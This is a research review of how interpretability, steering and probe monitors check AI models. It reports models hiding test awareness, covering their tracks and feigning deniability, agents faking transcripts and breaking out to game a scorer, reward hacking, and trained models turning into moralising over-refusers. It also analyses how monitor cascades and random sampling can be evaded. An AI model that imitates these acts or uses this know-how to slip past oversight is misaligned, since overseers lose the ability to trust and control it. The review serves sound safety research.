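Anyone reading the model's answers could see that it suspected a test, but not whether the suspicion was the reason it behaved well. Steering the model by changing its activations gave some evidence that it was. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but after steering it deleted them. This suggests that the model may sometimes register a test without mentioning it, which a reader of transcripts would miss.

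The effect was modest, though. The 8% rate came from 100 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%, and picking the most effective of 14 directions tends to exaggerate the rate. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised the new model's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, the new model's rate stayed at zero. Most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore seems to be real.

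Anthropic also considers less interesting explanations. A direction chosen to represent testing might also partly represent ethics. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual for misbehaviour on such tests and might mean that the steering had damaged its reasoning. In longer conversations, the model misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing its own aims, so recognising a test may simply remind a model of its principles.

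Later Claude models have had similar checks. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

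The measurements for Claude Mythos 5.2 were more ambitious than earlier ones and harder to interpret. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a second model scored how much awareness of a test had shaped Mythos's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for connecting this awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

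cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A model might think about being tested while it makes a choice and still have chosen the same way without the thought. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment addressed this by removing the thought and observing what happened. A score for how often the thought occurs can't replace that, and it is needed more now that the thought occurs more often.

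OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It doesn't describe any of them as examining a model's internals. In one study, it compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in comparable real work. Models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected the warnings more often in real work than in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from Anthropic's experiment. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use.

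Where developers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, the comparison is more convincing than steering, which might damage the model. But developers can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on artificial tests. Suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested is one of the few ways to find out whether its good behaviour in those tests depends on that suspicion.

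### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Internals can also help people interpret a model's ambiguous actions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't supposed to make. It then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Features that Anthropic had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a tool that describes activations in words produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

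In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It gave a range around the answer that was narrow, but not suspiciously so. The tool's description mentioned keeping "plausible deniability" and the risk that an exact answer would look suspicious.

A reader could find the first act, in which the model inserted code and then removed it, without examining the model's internals. The internals helped in judging its intent. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete a user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The final version seems to behave better.

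It is less clear how much the descriptions added to a careful reading of the transcript. They came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was trained to describe single activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, says that this model may invent things, but that Anthropic treats a concept as well supported when it recurs across many positions in the text. But a language model inclined to read concealment into a passage may do so at every position. A good control would be to give another copy of the model only the transcript and ask it what was going on. If it also answered "a cleanup to avoid detection", the activations would have confirmed that interpretation but would not have been needed to reach it.

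Steering gives a different kind of evidence, which suggests that emotional features influence what Mythos Preview does. According to the notes, steering the model towards pleasant emotions increases destructive actions, and steering it towards unpleasant ones reduces them. In one case, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool for it, so it emptied them instead, even though a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

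### What investigators used after real incidents

In 2026, AI agents did real damage that investigators had to explain. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that nobody examined the model's internals, as far as the published reports show. He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A word search is weak evidence by itself, since investigators could have used probes under another name. But METR also wrote that neither it nor OpenAI's researchers could still query the main model. Without running the model again, they couldn't have steered it, and they could have read its activations only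 if OpenAI had stored them at the time.

The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from the message board the agents had used to communicate. METR concluded from reading this evidence that the agents' main goal was to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched extensively how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found some successful faking in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of it was small in scale, but METR couldn't rule out better attempts that it had missed. Activations would have been an independent source of evidence, because editing a transcript doesn't change a stored record of the agent's computations.

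Henry sees the incident as a case for reading internals, but it is at least as good a case for reading transcripts sooner. According to OpenAI's report, the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running when the agents escaped. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product after the event, but even if it is too favourable, it suggests that monitoring transcripts could have prevented the damage. Google DeepMind had also pointed out the previous December that existing white-box methods tend to work poorly on long episodes with many agents and tools.

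Anthropic has had incidents of its own. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Although Anthropic had been auditing its models' internals for about a year by then, it attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

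Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the change. It also lists as a limit of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes explaining misbehaviour of this kind. To show that examining internals changes the conclusions of such an investigation, Anthropic would have to record what its investigators concluded from the transcripts before they looked at any activations, and then publish which conclusions changed.

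### If models stop writing their reasoning

In several of these cases, much of the evidence came from the models' written reasoning. METR used it to learn what the agents were trying to do, and researchers had earlier used it to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Investigators may be less able to rely on it in future.

Lindsey argued that internals are worth studying because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues designed their games with such models in mind, because a future model may not need a chain of thought to decide when and how to sandbag. They think it is probably too pessimistic to assume this of today's models.

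If models wrote down less of their reasoning, reading it would become a weaker alternative to interpretability, but interpretability itself would not improve. The auditing games suggest how other methods perform without written reasoning. AuditBench used Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce a separate chain of thought before it answers, and clever prompting still did better than white-box tools. In the UK sandbagging game, the red team trained its models to sandbag directly, so they never had to write down a plan. Prompting failed there, the probes gave a correct signal that nobody trusted, and retraining worked best. A developer that loses the chain of thought might therefore try more varied prompts or retraining before interpretability.

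Neither of those explains why a model did something. If a model breaks into a computer system without writing down its reasons, investigators can run it again in similar situations and see what changes its behaviour, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. This is harder if the model recognises the rerun as a test, and impossible if the model is no longer available. Its activations would then be the most direct evidence of its motives, provided that someone had stored them and had a reliable tool for interpreting them.

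While models still write out much of their reasoning, researchers can use that text to test interpretability tools that could replace reading it. When a model writes out a plan, they can hide the text from the tool and count how often it identifies the plan correctly. They can also count how often it reports a plan that isn't there. If later models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will have fewer cases to check, and the comparisons missing from today's system cards will be harder to make.

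## Whether monitors built for business customers would catch a catastrophic act

In the UK sandbagging game, probes picked up a signal that the auditors didn't trust enough to act on. But companies use probes every day to screen product traffic. Some protect customers' personal data, and others are meant to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Commercial assurance and catastrophe prevention overlap most in these products.

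### How a probe-based monitor works

A company can check its AI system by having a second language model read every conversation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), this may double the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of that added cost because it reads activations the first model already computes to answer.

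*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed for a probe and for a separate model, using Google's Gemma 3. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe scores every token, and the monitor averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average crosses a threshold, the monitor sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, usually a language model. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The first stage doesn't block anything by itself, so the company can set the threshold low and accept many false alarms.

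A cascade can also work without a model's internals. The Russian news article *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026) describes one called Watcher, which Apollo Research sells. Watcher checks an agent's actions for signs of data theft or unauthorised deletion, passes suspicious cases to a stronger model, and leaves the final decision to a person. It can work with any agent whose actions the customer can record. A probe needs activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually share. An outside firm can therefore probe open models, but it needs the developer's agreement to probe a closed one, as Goodfire has from OpenAI.

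### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted a filter to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that the filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and that the most important error to avoid was missing personal data. Goodfire couldn't train the filter on customers' real data, so it used invented messages.

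Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained a probe on SAE features to classify every token. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of personal data it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 96%. When Goodfire asked the same model to find the personal data, the score was 51%. Much larger models did about as well as the probe when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

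At Rakuten, SAE probes handled the move from invented messages to real ones better than simpler probes did, whereas in Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts the simpler probes did better on unfamiliar data. To explain the difference, Goodfire suggests that the move at Rakuten was a bigger change than in earlier tests, and that the Japanese text or the labelling of single tokens may also have mattered.

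But Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to do the job in the ordinary way. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at marking exactly where each item began and ended, and beat it when marking half of an item was enough. Rakuten could apparently have had an equally good filter without interpretability. Goodfire's main argument for probes is that a company can add new ones to the same small model at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the old ones.

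For catastrophic risk, the more important limitation is that the filter never examines Rakuten's agent. It uses activations from Llama, which reads the same message separately. Those activations can show that the message contains a phone number, but not what the agent will do with it. A filter of this kind could recognise a request for help with a weapon, but it couldn't detect a hidden aim in the agent unless the aim showed in the text.

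### Filters against weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's newer classifiers use probes to read the internal activations of the model they protect. They are meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation used separate language models and no probes. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it required 23.7% more compute and led Claude to refuse 0.38% more harmless questions.

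In the new system, a probe monitors every response as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes it. Suspicious exchanges go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

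| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One language model reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

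The cost saving is the firmest result. The figures for weaknesses are based on very few discoveries. The final system's figure comes from a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 28 per million, and the system may be no harder to break than the two before it. Still, in over 1,700 hours nobody found a method that got at least half the usual detail on all eight test questions.

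The language models' scores also agreed more with each other than with the probe's. This suggests that the probe makes partly different mistakes, which is what a developer wants from an additional safeguard.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because they resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 8.6% of short attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used to classify the same requests, missed the same share at over 10,000 times the cost. Using the probe and sending only the least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini products.

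The probe's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the type of harmless material. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of innocent questions about security and 11.5% of longer innocent conversations about security. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless readers know which harmless sessions the company tested it on.

Another limit is that the work covers only what users write and not what the model does in response. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

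They set the probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a product with very few attackers. A company that mainly feared one disastrous session would weight misses far more heavily and would have to pay for more second checks. It could use the same probe, so a commercial monitor and a catastrophe monitor differ partly in the threshold the company chooses.

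### When almost every alarm is false

In October 2026 Goodfire offered a monitor for AI agents on Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Press summaries report that it caught 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of harmless ones, but they also give figures of 93% and 5.5%. At either false-alarm rate, most of the sessions it flagged would be harmless if bad sessions are rare.

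Suppose a company handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 94 of them. It also flags 8.7% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 86,991, so only about one alert in 926 is real. If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, the company needs about 1,800 reviewers working eight-hour days. The second pair of figures gives 93 true alerts and 54,995 false ones, or about one real alert in 592.

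Adding a second check that confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones would leave about 85 true alerts and 870 false ones. One alert in 11 would then be real, and 20 reviewers would be enough. The second check is expensive to run, but it would be needed on fewer than 9% of all sessions.

| What reaches the reviewers | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
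|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the probe (94% and 8.7%) | 94 | 86,991 | 1 in 926 |
| Alerts from the probe (93% and 5.5%) | 93 | 54,995 | 1 in 592 |
| First probe, with a second check that confirms 1% of false alerts | 85 | 870 | 1 in 11 |
| First probe, with a second check that confirms 10% of false alerts | 85 | 8,699 | 1 in 104 |

The last row may be more realistic for agents. A harmless session that sets off the probe probably looks suspicious to a language model too, so the second check will make more mistakes on these sessions than on ordinary ones. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports results from a detector that the data company tried on its own staff's AI agents. It reads the agents' actions and doesn't use probes. Of the 610 sessions it flagged, reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as legitimate work, much of it defensive security or troubleshooting, and were uncertain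 about the rest.

Anthropic's cascade does better. At its measured rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Nobody knows how many of those refusals would involve real attempts to build a weapon, but even if all 500 were false alarms, people could read them all.

A second check can only remove alerts. In the example, it lowers the number of bad sessions caught from 94 to 85, and each further stage can lower it again. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag invented attacks but not how many of those attacks still reach a human reviewer after the later filters. GovAI recommends that companies publish the second figure.

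If only one of the million sessions is bad, the cascade still has about an 85% chance of catching it. But that alert would arrive among 870 false ones, so a reviewer could dismiss them all and be right more than 99.8% of the time. Catching 85% of bad sessions removes most of the loss for a business that loses a little money on each, but a single miss may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who makes ten attempts has about an 81% chance of getting at least one past the cascade, if the attempts are independent and nobody stops them after the first alert. A company gets far more protection from the same monitor if it shuts out the user or halts the agent at the first confirmed alert.

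### What carries over

Businesses now have a reason to buy protection against AI agents that break out of their assigned limits, though they had little reason to a few years ago. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* lists recent cases in which AI systems hacked a multibillion-dollar company, meddled with government data and sent the police a made-up homicide tip, all to raise their scores on tests. A customer who buys a monitor to avoid lawsuits over such conduct is paying to detect agents that exceed their permissions, and a loss of control might begin the same way.

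For misuse, the question of transfer may not arise, because Anthropic's classifiers already target mass-casualty weapons and run on a commercial product. Commercial pressure also seems to have improved them. A company will be tempted to weaken or drop a safeguard that adds almost a quarter to the computing needed for every answer and annoys customers with needless refusals. The temptation is much smaller when the safeguard needs only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation.

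Training methods may carry over too. Nobody has a collection of real catastrophes to train on, so developers have to invent examples. Rakuten's filter worked on real messages after training on invented ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a similar result for conversations in which serious harm was at stake. Its probes did about as well as medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the computing power. In both cases, though, what had to be detected was visible in the text to an ordinary reader.

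### What may not carry over

Invented examples help only with acts that somebody has thought of. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher who works on probes, writes that every kind of monitoring is much harder when people don't know what they are looking for. If they have real examples, they can train a probe on them or prompt a language model with them. An untrusted agent may have many ways to do harm, so its monitor has to detect kinds of attack that were not among its examples.

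In Google's tests, one simple probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts like those in its training data, and 99% when the prompts were far longer. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of attacks in the long prompts, without being trained on any. But the researchers knew about this problem and could measure their progress, which they couldn't do for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

OpenAI's monitoring is the nearest thing to a test of whether probes that detect misuse can also detect misalignment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its system for detecting misaligned behaviour, which the company expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Probes are the first layer, followed by a language model that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation before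 a person responds. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered most internal and external uses of its frontier models by November.

OpenAI doesn't rely on the probes where the danger is greatest. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that for frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the language-model reviewer. The article attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, presumably meaning that they might miss too much.

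OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes screen and clear. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Random sampling works well for behaviour that recurs. If the probes don't detect a fault, the sample will probably include it at least once by its 14th occurrence, and there is a 90% chance that it will by the 45th. If the fault happens only once, as a catastrophic act might, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%.

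The system's best results so far also provide little evidence about probes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In September, a model in training found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is impressive for a real incident, but it happened in a training run, and if training runs already skipped the probes in September, the reviewer caught it by reading what the model wrote and did.

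This fits the advice of a Google DeepMind researcher, who would use a language model rather than a probe for most classification tasks. Probes are mainly useful where a language model would cost too much or where people can't trust what the monitored model writes.

Probes have the least support in the second situation, which matters most for a catastrophe caused by the model itself. Rakuten's customers don't disguise their phone numbers to get past the filter, but a model might hide an aim of its own. *Probing is not enough* quotes researchers who called their own deception probe insufficient for a robust defence.

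The second check, a language model that reviews the agent, may weaken in the same situation because it depends on what the agent writes and does. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests its newest model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A cascade passes on only the alerts that the second check confirms, so if a model hid its purpose well enough, the reviewer could dismiss a correct alarm from the probe because the transcript looked clean. To prevent this, a company would have to send strong probe signals to a person even when the language model finds nothing wrong, and accept the extra false alarms.

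## Whether training on interpretability signals ruins them as a check

OpenAI now monitors its frontier models during training, so it can learn about misbehaviour while it can still change the models. A simple response is to lower a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The developer can't tell which from the monitor's output alone.

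### The argument for keeping interpretability out of training

Researchers usually test a model on examples held out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a similar independent check on alignment, since a model may have learned only to seem aligned. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on features or circuits, because doing so destroys the check's independence. He also thinks they should avoid using the check too often during one training run, because each change they make in response passes a little information about the test into training, though much more slowly than direct training on features or circuits would.

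In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz takes a stricter view, telling developers to train only on a model's final output and never on what they learn by analysing how the model produced it. He argues that a model under light pressure from a monitor will behave, because that is the easier way to avoid getting caught, but that under heavy pressure it will learn to fool the monitor. He also worries about indirect pressure, because if a developer fixes only the loopholes that a monitor finds, training may push the model towards the ones it misses. He cites a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

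OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising suspicious thoughts in models' written reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

Training models to pass a check can improve the models while making the check less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that a scan catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, 860 remain, of which 5 are deceptive, or 0.6%. Suppose the developer instead trains the flagged models until they pass, which makes four in five of the deceptive ones honest and teaches the rest to hide their deception. All 1,000 models then pass, and 24 of them are deceptive, or 2.4%. Training has made 76 deceptive models honest, but a clean scan is now much weaker evidence of honesty.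 The developer also can't learn from the scan whether one in five of the deceptive models it flagged learned to hide their deception or all of them did.

### Goodfire's intentional design

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), McGrath proposes using interpretability to guide training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, without knowing what the model learned from any one example. Intentional design would show them what each example teaches and let them choose which parts the model learns.

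His example is a text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

Training first computes a gradient, which gives the small change in the activations that would help the model predict the text. Goodfire then compares this gradient with the features of an SAE, which already have labels in words. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the gradient and the feature's direction, then multiplies the result by how active the feature is. It averages these scores over the text.

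Suppose a simplified model has three activations, and training on one token would push them by (0.5, 0.8, 0). A "maths" feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 2, so it scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. A "pirate" feature has the direction (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 3, so it scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Training on this token would therefore teach the model more pirate speech than maths. Goodfire's real breakdown also included features for encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths.

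The next step is to decide which parts of the update to keep. A user might write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", or a second language model might judge every example against a written constitution. Training would then apply the maths part of the update and leave out the pirate part. McGrath says algorithms for this last step exist, but he only names related methods and doesn't describe one. He also says the current techniques work on relatively simple behaviours.

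### Why deleting a direction fails

McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails to keep out pirate speech, because training on the texts still rewards it and the model develops another way to represent it.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why, using a simple two-layer network. Like McGrath, they work at Goodfire. They let the network learn to use an unwanted feature *x*, delete the direction that represents it, and continue training. Training then changes how the network writes *x* into its activations by

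−(*Pw*) · E[*δx*]

Here *w* is the set of weights the next layer uses to read the activations, *P* is the deletion, *δ* is the network's error on an example, and E is the average over examples. Because *x* used to help the network predict, deleting it makes the errors depend on *x*, so the average isn't zero. Training therefore immediately starts writing *x* into the remaining directions, favouring those the next layer already reads. In a simulation, the correlation between *x* and what the next layer received rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

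A researcher could keep finding the new direction and deleting that too. Fel and colleagues tried this in another small network. When they repeated the deletion every 20 steps or more, the feature grew back between deletions in a form that a simple probe could read. When they repeated it every 10 steps or fewer, the probe found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature. Even immediately after a deletion, its accuracy was 80%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 80.6%.

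The network had stored the feature as a product. Suppose the unwanted feature *u* and a useful feature *c* are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the network stores *u* × *c*. Whether *u* is +1 or −1, the stored number is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so a probe that compares averages finds no difference. But a later layer with access to *c* can multiply the stored number by it and recover *u*. A more complex probe, a small neural network, could still read the feature almost perfectly.

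Something similar happened in DINOv2, an image model that Fel and colleagues trained to tell land birds from water birds. They used a standard method to remove information about the background from a middle layer. Simple probes at that layer then did about as well as chance at telling water scenes from land scenes, but a more complex probe ranked water scenes above land scenes over 98% of the time. Two layers later, the simple probes worked again.

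In the research that Google DeepMind supervised, deleting directions during training did prevent emergent misalignment in some cases. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) offers an explanation based on training's tendency to take the easiest route. If the model can do well by learning something harmless, the deletion only has to be harder to get round than the harmless lesson is to learn. If the model needs the deleted concept to do well, the deletion has to withstand every workaround that training can find. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after the algorithm that computes gradients.

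### Rewards for correcting false statements

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied the principle to false statements by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked the false claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict which claims Gemini had marked.

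Two probes find claims in Gemma's text and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and the score becomes part of Gemma's reward. These reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, rather than the model in training, while the copy processes the text that the new model wrote.

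Goodfire's main result is a 58% reduction in false statements. For every 100 the original model would make, the trained model avoids 10 without any help. Inserting the model's retractions and corrections into its answer as it writes prevents another 35, apparently by making it more careful in the rest of the answer. A further 13 are made but then retracted or corrected. Training alone therefore accounts for a small part of the reduction. The researchers got a reduction of roughly 31%, over half of the total, by using the probes and inserting corrections with the untrained model.

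The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every case.

The reward probes also kept working in the one run that tested this, where they identified successful corrections equally well on the frozen copy and the trained model. McGrath's essay also stresses that a probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. It flagged 56% of all false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because training never rewarded the model for avoiding the detection probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the reward probes if training continued for longer.

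### Penalties for looking up the answer

Fel and colleagues ran a harder test, because the ordinary reward in their experiment favoured cheating. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its task awards points. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the exact number was in a file the model had been told not to open. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and slightly less on later attempts.

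The researchers scored each attempt with a probe for forbidden actions or with a direction derived from invented examples of cheating on programming tasks. They compared the score with those of other attempts at the same stage and subtracted it from the reward:

new reward = *r* − 0.4*s*

Here *r* is the ordinary reward and *s* is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average. A model that peeks and solves the puzzle on the first attempt might have *r* = 1 and *s* = 1, for a total of 0.6. One that solves it on the second attempt without peeking might have *r* = 0.9 and *s* = −1, for a total of 1.3.

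With ordinary rewards, the model went from peeking at the file in about 15% of attempts to doing so every time within ten updates. Penalising a random direction made no difference, and discarding the attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs. All the versions that used a real direction nearly eliminated peeking, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without peeking.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden answer file and were not part of the training. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of the puzzles, the model with ordinary rewards in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%. The model whose penalty came from a frozen scorer solved 71% of the puzzles without peeking, while the other penalised models solved 48% to 60%.

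The number puzzles, though, gave the model an easy alternative to cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn full marks by learning that pattern. This fits the principle of not fighting backprop, but makes the test less demanding than a task that is much harder to do honestly.

### What happened to the probes

A penalty can change a model in two ways. Let *s* be the probe's score for a text that the model writes with probability *p*. The gradient of the average score is

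E[*s* ∇log *p*] + E[∇*s*]

The first term changes how likely the model is to write each text, so that texts with high scores become rarer. The second directly trains the model to change its activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Training through the probe uses both terms, while using the score only as a reward removes the second.

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches on peeking and on harmful answers, for which they trained two smaller chat models. They tested the probes while the trained models read existing texts.

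| What the probe detects | Original probe before training | After training through the probe | After using scores only as rewards | New simple probe after training through the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions (accuracy) | 98% | 57% | 87–90% | 97–98% |
| Harmful answers (ranked above safe ones) | 87% | 58–64% | 84–86% | 84–86% |

Training a model through a probe nearly ruined the probe, as the objection predicts. But the information was still in the activations, and the researchers could train a new simple probe to find it. Using the probe's score only as a reward did much less damage, but the error rate still rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%, which would matter a great deal in a monitor that runs on every session.

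These figures only measure whether the trained model still registers a forbidden action when it reads one in an old text, so a probe might miss a new kind of cheating the model has learned since. Researchers also need labelled examples to train a new probe. They can get these for a forbidden file, since the computer records who opened it, but nobody has a reliable set of examples of natural deception.

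Nanda worried most about retraining a probe regularly during training, because that might teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read. In the harmful-answer experiment, retraining the probe after every update did no more damage than leaving it fixed. After a longer run of 400 updates, the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but a new simple probe still worked. The small network that stored its feature as a product did become unreadable to simple probes. This suggests that Nanda's worry is reasonable but that the effect may need the right conditions or more time.

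### What a frozen copy protects

If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the score depends only on the text. The model in training can't lower its score by changing its own activations, so training doesn't directly reward it for becoming harder to read. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire also hoped that the model would find it easier to learn to avoid false statements than to evade detection.

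But a frozen copy can detect only what another reader could find in the text. The peeking experiment used a separate, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the scorer instead of a copy. Like Rakuten's filter, such a scorer doesn't examine the model of concern. If that model developed a hidden aim during training that didn't show in its text, the scorer would have nothing to penalise. The arrangement helps keep the trained model's own activations available for a later test, but that test would still have to find the aim.

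The model can also learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Rewards from a frozen copy at first lowered the average harm score on one standard test from about 0.7 to 0.01, while training through the probe lowered it to 0.16 and 0.19. The models also refused 14% to 20% of safe questions. With further training, their answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless. Models have long exploited reward models in similar ways.

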